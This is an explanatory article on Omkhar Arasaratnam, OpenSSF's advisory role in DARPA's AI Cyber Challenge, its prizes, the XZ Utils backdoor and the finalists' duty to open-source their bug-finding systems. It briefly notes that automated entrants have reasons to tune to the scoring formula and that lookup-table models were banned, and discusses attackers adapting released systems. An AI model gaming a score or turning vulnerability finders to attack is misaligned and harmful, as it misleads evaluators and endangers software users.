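# Omkhar Arasaratnam, OpenSSF and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

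## How did Arasaratnam's OpenSSF come to advise DARPA's AI contest?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest in which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, offered prizes for AI systems that find and fix security flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA announced it in August 2023 and held the final in August 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed technology and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, served as "challenge advisor". Omkhar Arasaratnam, a security engineer, had become OpenSSF's general manager a hundred days before the announcement. He left OpenSSF in September 2024, a month after the semifinal.

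Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share under its license. Companies build it into their own products. DARPA (2023), citing Linux Foundation research, reported that it is in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of code beneath systems such as phones, cars and electrical grids. Volunteers write much of it. A project's maintainers review proposed changes and release new versions, and some projects have only one maintainer. In a farewell interview on OpenSSF's podcast, *What's in the SOSS?* (2024), Arasaratnam cited a Harvard Business School study that estimated the cost of producing open-source software at just over $4 billion and its value to users at about $8.8 trillion.

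A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. Log4Shell, a well-known vulnerability that became public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. It let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. A patch is a change to source code that removes a flaw while keeping the program working. Programmers often look for flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crash is only a symptom, so someone, usually the maintainer on a volunteer project, still has to reproduce it, find the cause, judge whether an attacker could use it and write a patch that breaks nothing else.

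Each AIxCC team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that works without human help. It searches a project's source code for vulnerabilities, tries to produce a proof of vulnerability (PoV, an input that shows a flaw is real by reliably triggering it), and writes a patch. Such systems predate today's language models. DARPA had published its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) for an earlier contest between them, which ended in 2016 and tested them on programs written for the contest. AIxCC used real open-source code and gave the teams large language models to work with.

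### Arasaratnam and OpenSSF

The Linux Foundation formed OpenSSF in August 2020 to pool the industry's work on open-source security. Its members are mostly companies. In an announcement on May 10, 2023, OpenSSF (2023) welcomed Hitachi, Lockheed Martin, Salesforce and SAP as members and introduced Arasaratnam as general manager. It also reported $2.5 million each from Microsoft and Google for Alpha-Omega, its project that works directly with maintainers to improve the security of important open-source code. Microsoft and Google, two of the four AI companies in AIxCC, were therefore already funding OpenSSF's work three months before the contest began.

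Arasaratnam started in technical support at IBM in the late 1990s. He told OpenSSF in the farewell interview that IBM wanted Linux to run well on its PowerPC processors, and that he had spare time and an interest in the subject. He became a maintainer of Gentoo, a version of Linux, for 64-bit PowerPC and contributed to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. He later led security organizations at Google, JPMorgan Chase, Credit Suisse, Deutsche Bank and TD Bank Group, among others. At OpenSSF he took over from Brian Behlendorf, who stayed on as chief technology officer.

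At the end of his first month, Arasaratnam told the Linux Foundation that his new job was largely a matter of setting priorities. He said there is never enough time or money to fix everything in security, and that after 20 years in the field he worried constantly about giving too low a priority to a flaw that would become the next Log4Shell. A program that could find and repair flaws cheaply would have obvious appeal to an organization with those limits.

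He held the post for about sixteen months. In the farewell interview, which OpenSSF published on September 17, 2024, he said he was proud of board meetings that had become boring and of a scheme of quarterly grants for the foundation's technical projects. AIxCC did not come up. He joined LinkedIn in October 2024 and still worked there in spring 2026. ELC's events page for engineering managers, *Roundtable with Omkhar Arasaratnam, InfoSec Distinguished Engineer at LinkedIn*, describes him as the company's first Distinguished Engineer for Information Security.

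### The announcement of August 9, 2023

DARPA, the White House and the Linux Foundation published announcements on the same day, timed for Black Hat USA, a large security conference in Las Vegas. Perri Adams, the DARPA program manager in charge, presented AIxCC as a first-of-its-kind collaboration between top AI companies, led by DARPA. DARPA was still vague about the companies' role, saying they would make their "cutting-edge technology and expertise" available to competitors.

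Four months later, DARPA gave more detail about the offer in *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023). The agency promised that the four companies would provide credits for their language models and for computing to competitors who met the eligibility and application requirements. The companies would also design some of the challenges. The announcement gave no dollar value for the credits, but DARPA promised details before the contest's kickoff. Teams could begin to use the companies' resources on March 29, 2024.

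DARPA and the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) both said that OpenSSF would guide teams in building AI systems to address problems such as the security of critical infrastructure and software supply chains (all the outside code that a product depends on). In the latter, Arasaratnam welcomed the chance to advise DARPA. The White House said OpenSSF would also help ensure that the winning code "is put to use right away" in protecting the country's most vital software. In August 2023, no team had yet entered, and the final was two years away.

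Neither DARPA nor the Linux Foundation explained in these announcements how the agency chose OpenSSF. DARPA did say it wanted such an advisor because most of the code that needs protection is open source, and community volunteers often develop it. Andrew Carney, who helped to run the contest for DARPA, gave a similar account on OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). He said government agencies had seen a need to support the open-source community and a chance to apply language models to the problem, and he called the work with the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF "a huge piece" of that. DARPA can run a contest on copies of open-source projects without asking anyone, but it cannot make the maintainers accept a patch, and OpenSSF already worked with many of them.

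DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) defines "collaborators" as organizations that have signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the agency to support or advise the contest, and bars them from competing. On the contest's website, DARPA listed OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation as collaborators, along with the AI companies and the two Las Vegas conferences. OpenSSF therefore probably signed such an agreement, although DARPA may have used the word more loosely on the website than in the rules.

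### Timetable and prizes

DARPA first planned three rounds. Up to 20 teams would advance from a qualifying event in spring 2024 to a semifinal at DEF CON, the hacking conference that follows Black Hat each August, and up to five of those would reach a final at DEF CON a year later. Small businesses could apply for government research funding to take part, while everyone else would enter on an open track at their own expense.

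In December 2023 DARPA merged the qualifying event with the semifinal to give teams more time to build, and raised the number of places in the final from five to seven. It also replaced the research funding for small businesses with a separate prize competition, in which up to seven firms could win $1 million each based on a written concept. Firms that had applied for the old funding could reuse their material.

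The new timetable ran as follows:

- December 13, 2023: registration opened.
- March 11, 2024: DARPA was to announce the small-business winners.
- March 29, 2024: kickoff.
- July 15, 2024: deadline for submitting a CRS to the semifinal.
- August 8–11, 2024: semifinal at DEF CON.
- August 2025: final at DEF CON.

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, according to *SoK* (2026), a research paper that analyzes the contest.

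These changes account for most of the confusion over how much money was at stake. The Linux Foundation gave $18.5 million at the launch, and DARPA's rules of March 2024 have $29.5 million. Both figures are right for their date:

| Prizes | Plan of August 2023 | Plan from December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business competition | none (research funding instead) | 7 × $1 million = $7 million |
| Places in the final | 5 × $2 million = $10 million | 7 × $2 million = $14 million |
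| Top three in the final | $4 million + $3 million + $1.5 million = $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Total | $18.5 million | $29.5 million |

The breakdown in the August column is a reconstruction, but it adds up exactly to the published total, and the money for the two extra places in the final matches the "$4 million" in the title of DARPA's December announcement. At the launch, the White House cited "almost $20 million" in prizes and counted $7 million for small businesses separately, which gives nearly the same total.

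In March 2024, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research on DARPA's model, joined as a partner. Cyberattacks had been disrupting American hospitals and pharmacies, and ARPA-H wanted tools that could protect medical devices and hospital systems. According to DARPA (2024), ARPA-H committed $20 million to reward top performers and help move the resulting technology into health care. DARPA described this as an expansion of the prize pool, but the rules it issued eight days later still listed the total as $29.5 million, so adding the two figures together would be a mistake.

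At the final, the two agencies added $1.4 million for teams that integrated their systems into real infrastructure software, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. In *Hack to the Future*, Helen Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that worked on the contest's aftermath, puts the total prize money at $30.5 million without a breakdown. That is $1 million more than the total in the rules and $400,000 less than that total plus the late addition.

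### What the challenge advisor did

OpenSSF set up a project for the work called GaiaCS, for "generative AI and autonomy for cybersecurity". On December 16, 2023, OpenSSF (2023) introduced the people behind it, including two newcomers, Will Pearce and Nick Landers. Pearce had led AI red teams at Nvidia and Microsoft, which attacked the companies' own AI systems to find weaknesses. Landers had run research at two security firms, Silent Break Security and NetSPI, and had built tools for the same kind of authorized attack. Both had built capture-the-flag competitions, hacking games in which players score by breaking into prepared targets.

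The other two were already at OpenSSF. David A. Wheeler, its director of open source supply chain security, also taught secure programming to graduate students at George Mason University. Harry Toor, Arasaratnam's chief of staff, had worked in US defense and intelligence for more than eleven years and had helped establish the Pentagon's office for data and AI.

OpenSSF listed five aims for its advisory role:

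- releasing the contest's projects, tools and research as open source wherever possible (DARPA's rules separately obliged finalists to release their systems);
- publishing background material and techniques, so that teams would try a wider range of approaches;
- having the scoring and the contest's own systems go through adversarial testing, so that the results would be fair and would mean something outside the contest;
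- giving teams constructive feedback;
- encouraging people to enter.

Pearce and Landers fitted the third aim best. A contest with millions of dollars in prizes and fully automated entrants gives teams a reason to tune their systems to the scoring formula, and people who have built hacking games know where players look for shortcuts. OpenSSF wrote in the same post that nobody can guarantee the results of research.

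DARPA said in December 2023 that it would also work with OpenSSF to design the contest's test material, called "challenge projects". Each was a copy of a real open-source project to which the organizers had added synthetic vulnerabilities, modeled on entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The semifinal used five: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite3, and two Java programs, Jenkins and Apache Tika.

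DARPA's draft scoring formula shows why realism mattered. A CRS earned points for finding vulnerabilities and for repairing them. One multiplier rewarded systems that handled many classes of flaw, and another penalized those that submitted many wrong guesses. To score well, a patch had to fix the flaw, preserve the program's intended functions, and most likely be acceptable in the real world. Maintainers ordinarily make that last judgment. DARPA published the draft with a sample challenge and took comments from the technical community until January 15, 2024.

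It is awkward to help design a contest while giving feedback to its competitors. On a 2026 episode of OpenSSF's podcast, its host, CRob, told Carney that an "ethical wall" had separated the organizers, OpenSSF and the competing teams during the contest. The rules also forbade teams to share technical approaches with one another. The launch's phrase "guiding teams" must therefore have meant something closer to published advice than to coaching. Arasaratnam gave some public advice of this kind in October 2023, when he and Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, joined Adams on *The AI Cyber Challenge* (2023), an episode of DARPA's podcast.

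After the semifinal, the emphasis moved toward maintainers. Wheeler (2024) reported the results to an open-source security mailing list in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*. Jeff Diecks, OpenSSF's technical program manager for AIxCC, described the job for the coming year as liaison between open-source communities and the contest. In *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential*, Diecks (2024) invited maintainers who wanted their project considered as a challenge in the final to contact OpenSSF, which would help coordinate with the organizers. He wrote this on August 28, 2024, about three weeks before Arasaratnam's farewell interview.

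OpenSSF stayed involved after Arasaratnam left, and in 2025 DARPA still counted it among those giving expertise to organizers and participants. The contest also left it with a task that the 2023 announcements had not mentioned. Besides the synthetic vulnerabilities planted for the contest, the teams' systems had found what looked like real-world ones, and someone had to check each of these before reporting it to a maintainer. OpenSSF brought in OSTIF for that, as Woeste recounts, and OSTIF gave the work to a security firm called Ada Logics.

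## What has Arasaratnam said about AI that finds and fixes bugs?

Arasaratnam said little in public about AI that finds and fixes bugs while he ran OpenSSF, and most of what he said was encouraging. He welcomed DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) at its launch in August 2023, mentioned it in a statement on AI policy that November, and discussed AI with guests on OpenSSF's podcast in 2024. He hoped for good results but did not discuss how the systems might work. He was more specific about the false information AI can generate, and about a backdoor of a kind that AIxCC did not test for.

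### Statements in 2023

Arasaratnam's three-sentence launch statement of August 9, 2023, which the Linux Foundation published, mentioned AI only in the contest's name. He called open-source software an essential part of the nation's critical infrastructure and said it was in everyone's interest to find new ways of making the open-source supply chain "secure by construction". He looked forward to the contest producing a safer supply chain "for the greater public good".

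Two days later, Perri Adams of DARPA was due to moderate a 20-minute panel at DEF CON on the reasons for the contest. The Linux Foundation announced the panel without naming the speakers. Matt Knight of OpenAI later recalled first meeting Arasaratnam at DEF CON that year in connection with AIxCC, so Arasaratnam was probably at the conference, but he may not have been on the panel.

In September OpenSSF brought government officials and companies together in Washington for a summit on open-source security. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Gathers US Government and Industry Leaders at Secure Open Source Software* (2023), participants began to explore where AI and open source meet. They used AIxCC as their example of using AI to protect open-source code, and they also discussed the security of the open-source packages that AI depends on. In his statement for the summit, Arasaratnam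 said that the open-source community, companies, consumers and government share responsibility for securing open-source software. He did not mention AI, but Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, spoke of using it to make open source more secure.

DARPA's summary of its October 20 podcast with Arasaratnam lists OpenSSF's role and advice to potential competitors among the subjects, but does not quote him.

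Arasaratnam's one statement on AI regulation came on November 1, two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. In OpenSSF's *US White House Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), he welcomed the order, saying it would encourage AI innovation "like the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge" and keep the results safe and fair. He must have meant the contest as an example of the right kind of innovation, since DARPA had announced it almost three months before the order. The rest of the post, which is in OpenSSF's own voice, highlights a part of the order that told the Defense and Homeland Security departments to try using AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

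OpenSSF made bolder claims in its own name than Arasaratnam did. In December 2023 it wrote that AI had become better at finding vulnerabilities and generating code, and described a future in which programs discover and fix flaws before they can affect real systems. That post does not quote Arasaratnam. OpenSSF's (2024) announcement that it was joining the US government's AI safety consortium doesn't quote him either, and instead quotes Jay White, co-chair of OpenSSF's working group on AI security.

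### The XZ Utils backdoor

In the spring of 2024, reporters asked Arasaratnam about a different threat, an attack on XZ Utils, an open-source data compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project in 2022. According to Bansal and Scott (2024), in *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor*, Tan and a group of other accounts questioned the original maintainer's ability to look after the project and pressed for Tan's promotion. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, eventually gave way. Tan then added a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that ran the software. Anyone with the right encryption key could use it to run their own code, according to the Wilson Center's *How to Secure Open Source Software*. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor, Fortune (2024) reported.

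"This is not kindergarten stuff," Arasaratnam said in Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on*. On April 15 he and Robin Bender Ginn, the executive director of the OpenJS Foundation, which looks after widely used JavaScript projects, published *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*. They warned that XZ might not be an isolated case, because OpenJS had intercepted a similar attempt to take over a project. Arasaratnam told Satter (2024), a Reuters reporter, that it was unclear what those people wanted, since "we stopped them before they got that far", but he suspected that they had meant to plant backdoors too.

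He also discussed such takeovers that spring on a CyberScoop podcast episode, *Omkhar Arasaratnam on open source security; AI dogfighting*. The "AI dogfighting" in the title refers to the other half of the episode, another guest's report on fighter jets.

AIxCC did not test for attacks like the XZ backdoor. A CRS showed that a flaw was real by producing a PoV, which suits accidental mistakes. If a program can be made to read past the end of its memory, the right input will crash it or set off a testing tool. The XZ backdoor's author designed it to work without crashing anything, and only for someone who held the key. A fuzzer has practically no chance of guessing such a key, and even a system that read the code and flagged it as suspicious could not have produced the triggering input.

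Finding and fixing bugs also depends on an honest maintainer receiving the report. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Tan's email address replaced his as XZ's main contact for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. If the service had then found a flaw in XZ, the report would have gone to the attacker. Some months later, a newcomer called "Hans Jansen" submitted patches that made XZ use a Linux feature for choosing among versions of a function, and Tan merged them. It later emerged that the backdoor needed that feature.

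An AI system might in principle notice something odd in such a history by looking at who proposed each change and who pushed for it. AIxCC gave no points for that because DARPA based the scores on finding and fixing flaws in code, whereas the attack on XZ began with the pressure on Collin. In a passage that Noyes (2024) copied to a mailing list, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam conceded that their recommended security practices "will not thwart a persistent social engineering attack", though these might improve a project's security in general.

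### "Secure by construction"

The phrase "secure by construction" in Arasaratnam's launch statement does not quite fit AIxCC. Software is secure by construction against a kind of flaw if the way programmers build it prevents that flaw. In AIxCC, machines had to find and remove flaws in existing code.

On April 23, 2024, eight days after the XZ alert, OpenSSF (2024) released an interview in which Arasaratnam discussed prevention at some length with Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google. Kern said that the traditional approach was to train developers and then review and test their code, and that in Google's experience it had "not actually worked all that well". One of his examples was SQL injection. Programs assemble database queries from pieces of text, some of which come from users. If a programmer forgets to neutralize a user's text even once, an attacker can slip a command into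 the query. A large application has many places where this can happen, so somebody eventually misses one.

Google changed the function that sends a query to the database so that it no longer accepts ordinary text. It now accepts only a special type of value, which programmers can make only with libraries that security engineers wrote. If a programmer passes in ordinary text, the program does not compile. Arasaratnam said approvingly that developers no longer have to spend mental effort on cleaning up text, and that newcomers who have never heard of the problem are "forced into" the safe method. He also liked that the engineers who write these libraries have to answer other developers' questions about them, which gives the engineers a reason to make the libraries easy to use.

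He was more skeptical of claims that a programming language can eliminate a whole class of flaws. Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list or using memory the program has already released, are common in C and C++ because programmers have to do the checking themselves. Kern said that a large program may have tens of thousands of places where such a mistake is possible. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Arasaratnam said that people who have been in software for a while tend to meet such bold claims with "a bit of cynicism", and asked Kern to explain how the languages do it. He also said that rewriting everything in a safe language is not simple, and Kern agreed. Unless machine learning brought a breakthrough in automatic rewriting, Kern expected most existing C++ code to stay in use until it would be retired anyway, and the move to safer languages to take decades.

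That is a good argument for AIxCC, although neither of them made it. Prevention mostly helps new code. The Linux kernel, Nginx and SQLite, three of the five programs in the semifinal, consist mainly of C code that nobody is about to replace, so somebody has to repair its flaws. Arasaratnam may have meant "secure by construction" loosely, as a long-term aim that the contest would contribute to. A project could also run a CRS on every proposed change and catch some flaws before release, though code may still contain flaws when the search finds none.

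Formal verification can settle that question for particular kinds of flaw. It uses a mathematical proof, which a computer checks step by step, to show that a program has some property on every input the proof covers. Fuzzing tries only some of those inputs. The proof does not rule out flaws on other inputs or flaws of other kinds.

Near the end of the interview, Kern mentioned that the White House had just published a memo on memory safety and formal methods, which he said he would not have believed a couple of years earlier. Arasaratnam did not pursue the point, although a proof that a program is free of some kind of flaw is closer to his phrase at the launch than a list of patched bugs is.

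### Podcasts about AI in 2024

Arasaratnam spoke most openly about AI in an OpenSSF episode released on May 7, 2024. His guest was Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business and a member of OpenSSF's governing board. Russinovich used AI to learn about unfamiliar subjects. Arasaratnam said he had a "personal concern" about this because the answer might be wrong, and he attributed the concern to being aware of his own limitations. He mentioned a Canadian airline whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about a bereavement ticket. The passenger sued the airline and won.

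Russinovich shared the worry. He put the rate of such errors, or hallucinations, at between 5% and 20% or 30% on some kinds of task, and recommended checking a model's output in stages. For code, that can mean reading it, running it, and then testing whether it does what it should. AIxCC relied on a similar check: a model that describes a nonexistent vulnerability cannot produce a working PoV for it.

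Arasaratnam then asked how AI might help to secure open-source software, "whether it be challenges like the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge" or more generally. Russinovich suggested code review and smarter fuzzing, and said AI could already do a good job of explaining undocumented code. Arasaratnam replied that even if a model slightly misread the code, a reader who knew the programming language could presumably spot the mistake, and the error rate would probably still be lower than if the reader had worked through all the code alone.

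This is the closest he came to judging how reliable AI is with code. He was guessing, and he was talking about explanations that a person would check. He called the method "almost semi-automatic", whereas AIxCC required systems to work without human help. His argument is also weakest where people would most want such explanations, because someone who relies on a summary of long, unfamiliar code would find it hard to notice that the summary is wrong.

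On June 4 OpenSSF released Arasaratnam's conversation with Knight, which they had recorded shortly after entries for the contest's open track closed on April 30. After discussing AI's dependence on open-source software, Arasaratnam asked how AI could improve the security of open source. Knight said that security teams are short of expertise, speed and scale, and that AI could help with all three. He thought that language models had so far done poorly at finding and fixing flaws in source code, and that success in AIxCC would take much more than clever prompts. Arasaratnam did not say whether he agreed, but replied that he was "really looking forward to seeing what our competitors come up with".

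His last two episodes came out in September, after the semifinal. In the first, OpenSSF had him interview engineers from Google and Microsoft about protecting AI models from tampering, whereas AIxCC was about using AI to secure other software. He asked why anyone would need to trace where a model came from. Mihai Maruseac, one of the Google engineers, answered that a record of a model's origin can reveal whether someone altered it between training and use.

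In the second, his farewell interview with OpenSSF, the host asked Arasaratnam what challenges lay ahead for open source. He worried that communities would split into "little fiefdoms", whose walls attackers could easily jump. He wanted companies and governments to pay more, and hoped for an American version of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which puts public money into open-source software. He also said that some of the problems were neither financial nor technical. He did not mention AI in his answer, either as a danger or as a remedy.

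Arasaratnam recalled that early drafts of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act had raised fears that maintainers would be liable for defects in their software, and he said such liability did not fit the culture of open source. He did not say whether a similar concern applies when a volunteer accepts a patch from an AI system and the patch breaks something. He also did not discuss, in his written statements or these OpenSSF podcasts, whether attackers could use the same kind of system to find flaws first, how volunteers would cope with a flood of machine-written bug reports, or what might go wrong if people lost control of such a system.

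## What did finalists have to release as open source?

Under section 3.4 of the contest rules, DARPA required each of the seven finalists to release as open source both the CRS it had entered in the semifinal and the one it entered in the final. Teams could hold back their own older code and any commercial products their systems relied on, including language models. OpenSSF, which had made open release one of its aims as challenge advisor, publicized the requirement and helped with the release. All seven teams had published their systems by September 22, 2025, according to DARPA.

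### Section 3.4

Version 5 of the rules, which DARPA issued on March 29, 2024, applied the open-source requirement only to teams that advanced past the semifinal. The other 35 of the 42 entrants did not have to release their systems, even if they had won $1 million in the small-business competition. Small firms still had to include a release plan in their concept papers that named a suitable license, listed the parts they expected to withhold and described any risks. The plan counted for 10% of the score.

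A top-seven team could refuse the open-source requirement, but would lose its $2 million prize and its place in the final. A team that accepted was agreeing to publish a second system that it had not yet finished.

Each team had to release "all source code and artifacts, including, but not limited to, models" that it produced for its entry, under a license approved by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source. That definition rules out licenses that exclude particular people or uses, so a team could not bar competitors from using its system or limit it to defensive work. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) included the MIT License as a sample. That license lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

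Finalists had two weeks from the end of the final to publish. If they didn't, DARPA could disqualify them or release their systems itself. Disqualification would have cost the top three their prizes of $1.5 million to $4 million. Kathleen Fisher, the head of the DARPA office that ran the contest, said in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that teams had to open-source their technology "to get their money". The other four had no final prize to lose, and section 3.4 does not mention paying back the $2 million from the semifinal.

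DARPA's power to publish was probably the stronger threat for those four. Finalists had to give the agency everything needed to build and run both systems. For the final, they also had to keep every competing version in a private GitHub repository provided by the organizers, with a license file at the top level, so DARPA would already have had the code and the license.

### What teams could keep

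Section 3.4 exempted intellectual property that existed before the contest's kickoff on March 29, 2024. The contest had been public since August 2023, so a team could have spent more than seven months on code that it would not have to release.

The other exemption was for external commercial products. Suppose a company enters a system made up of a fuzzer it wrote in 2021 and a control program it wrote in the summer of 2024. The control program sends pieces of a project's code to Anthropic's model Claude with a prompt, or written instruction, to look for memory errors. If Claude reports one, the program asks Claude for an input that would trigger the error and runs the project on that input. If the project crashes, the program asks Claude for a patch.

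The company has to publish the control program. It also has to publish the prompts, since it wrote them for its entry, although section 3.4 does not mention prompts by name. It can keep its fuzzer private, but any changes it made for the contest would presumably count as new work. Claude stays closed because it is Anthropic's commercial product. Anyone who downloads the release has to pay Anthropic to use Claude and, if the company withheld its fuzzer, find another fuzzer.

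Because of this exemption, the open-source releases left out a central part of the finalists' systems, the language models. According to *SoK*, about 94% of the finalists' spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest to Google and xAI. If a company retires one of those models, nobody outside the company can run the published system exactly as it ran in the contest.

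### Custom models

In the semifinal, teams could use only commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), a post by the finalist Trail of Bits. For the final, DARPA also allowed models that teams had trained or adapted themselves, and its guide set separate terms for those models.

A team had to publish its model's architecture, configuration and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. DARPA encouraged teams to publish the training data too, but required them only to make it available to the organizers. Teams also had to give the organizers what they needed to reproduce the model, including the scripts for preparing the data and training the model, and a description of the necessary hardware. Teams had to get each model approved at least seven days before a round. DARPA clarified these terms on June 6,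 2025, less than three weeks before the scored round began.

Access to the training data would have helped the organizers catch one kind of cheating. The guide prohibited models that worked like a lookup table, matching projects to their known vulnerabilities, and it is hard to tell from weights alone what a model has memorized. The public got the weights without the data, so others can run a model and train it further but cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from.

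These terms mattered to very few teams. *SoK* reports that two finalists adapted open models and only one used them in the final. The paper attributes this to the cost and uncertainty of training and the difficulty of getting data, and does not mention the duty to release weights. That duty still gave companies another reason to rent a model such as Claude, because they would have had to release any model they built themselves.

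### Revisions and OpenSSF's part

The requirement may have started out weaker. DARPA's August 2023 announcement of the contest did not mention any duty to release systems, and *The White House's AI Cyber Challenge aims to crowdsource national security solutions*, a news digest from Best of AI, reported that the winning team would be "encouraged" to open-source its program. That is thin evidence, but DARPA certainly changed the requirement later. The change log in DARPA's rules records revisions on October 26 and December 13, 2023, and lists section 3.4 again among the sections changed in March 2024. The log does not give the earlier wording, so it is unclear whether DARPA turned a request into a duty or only adjusted an existing one. DARPA published the March 2024 text a month before open-track registration closed and more than four months before any team had to accept a semifinal prize.

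OpenSSF, then led by Arasaratnam, may have advised DARPA on the revisions in late 2023, but DARPA's December announcement mentions OpenSSF only as a partner in designing the challenge projects. After the semifinal, Wheeler told the open-source security mailing list about the requirement and referred readers to DARPA's rules for the exact wording.

That month, OpenSSF's Jeff Diecks said that teams would have to hand their projects over to OpenSSF, which would become the projects' steward, according to The Register's *DARPA, ARPA-H award $14m to 7 AIxCC semifinalists, with a catch* (2024). DARPA told The Register that the details would not be settled until the final. Section 3.4 does not require such a handover, and the contest's online archive lists each system under its team's name. Shortly before the final, Diecks described a smaller role in *OpenSSF at DEF CON 33*, writing that OpenSSF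 was working with DARPA and ARPA-H to open-source the systems and designing a program to help projects adopt them. OpenSSF later described its own and the Linux Foundation's contribution to the contest as "additional consulting around open source".

### Arguments over open release

DARPA (2024) said the requirement would get the technology to security specialists and software developers sooner. When the winners were announced, DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, added that current methods of finding and patching flaws are slow and expensive and depend on a limited workforce, while attackers already use AI (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). Cost matters particularly to volunteers. Woeste said the contest was meant to produce open-source tools that would help developers find and fix bugs at minimal cost, in a field that is badly short of money.

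Publishing the code also lets outsiders check what the teams built. For *SoK*, at least two security experts reviewed each finalist's code. Where the code contradicted what a team had told the researchers, *SoK* relies on the code.

Releasing the systems also makes them available to attackers. According to *SoK*, someone could adapt a system to produce working attacks, or use the paper's catalog of techniques to build attack tools faster. Contest data could also expose real-world vulnerabilities before users have installed the patches. But a CRS repairs flaws as well as finding them, so the paper argues that defenders can use it to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Google's OSS-Fuzz is based on the same idea. The researchers concluded that the benefits of publishing their paper outweighed the risks, though they included contest organizers and members of three finalist teams, who had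 an interest in that conclusion.

Their argument depends on defenders running the systems and users installing the patches. An attacker needs only the part of a system that finds flaws. But a PoV usually just crashes a program, and turning a crash into control of someone's computer takes more work.

The exemption for commercial models gives some protection, since Anthropic or OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses a model. But five of the seven systems used LiteLLM, a tool for calling models from many companies, so an attacker could probably switch to a less restricted one. As a more direct safeguard, the organizers privately reported the real-world vulnerabilities found in the final to maintainers and withheld the details until a fix was out or 90 days had passed.

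The released systems have probably become less useful to attackers since then. *SoK* notes that by early 2026 general-purpose models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become very good at finding and repairing bugs. An attacker with access to such a model has less need of a system from 2025.

Companies had a different reason to object, since publishing a system means giving up the exclusive right to sell it. According to DARPA's guide, one of the final's objectives was to "seed the next generation of software companies" that could fix security flaws at scale, and it seems odd to make such companies give their product away. Part of DARPA's answer was to offer each finalist up to $200,000 besides the prizes, in steps of $10,000, for putting its technology to work in critical infrastructure software. In DARPA's podcast episode, Winchell described this money as help with bringing the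 teams' products to market. A company can also sell support or a hosted version of open-source software, and section 3.4 let it keep its older code.

Trail of Bits, a security company that finished second, seemed happy with the arrangement. Michael Brown, who spoke for the team in the same episode, called the company "big believers in open source" and said that security needs "a rising tide that lifts all ships". None of the seven finalists turned down the terms, and doing so would have meant giving up $2 million, a large sum for a small company or a university group.

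### The releases of August 2025

Before the final results came out, Diecks expected at least four systems to be released on August 8, 2025, and the rest soon afterward. DARPA announced four releases that day and promised the other three "in the coming weeks". Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reported the same numbers from the conference but called the systems "models".

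DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* named the first four teams to release their systems and scheduled a fifth for August 10. The next date it listed, August 24, was two weeks after DEF CON ended and presumably applied to the last two teams. By September 22, DARPA had reported that all seven systems were available under approved licenses. The team descriptions below come mainly from ARPA-H.

| Team | Who was behind it | System | Release in 2025 |
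|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | Hacking team founded at UC Santa Barbara | Artiphishell | August 8 |
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities | Atlantis | August 8 |
| Theori | Security company in the US and South Korea | RoboDuck | August 8 |
| Trail of Bits | Security company in New York | Buttercup | August 8 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | Academics and students led from Texas A&M University | FuzzingBrain | Planned for August 10 |
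| 42-b3yond-6ug | Five universities, led by Northwestern | BugBuster | By September 22 |
| Lacrosse | Smart Information Flow Technologies, a small research company | Lacrosse | By September 22 |

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to a semifinal and a final release for every team, fourteen releases in all, as section 3.4 required. It doesn't give dates or licenses, so it doesn't show whether the last two teams met the deadline. It also doesn't list what each team withheld under the exemptions.

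Some teams published more than they had to. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open source* (2025) announced the release of both contest versions and a third that runs on an ordinary laptop, with AI costs an individual project could afford. In September, Team Atlanta leader Kim and 45 co-authors published *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report on the winning system, along with material to help others reproduce the work.

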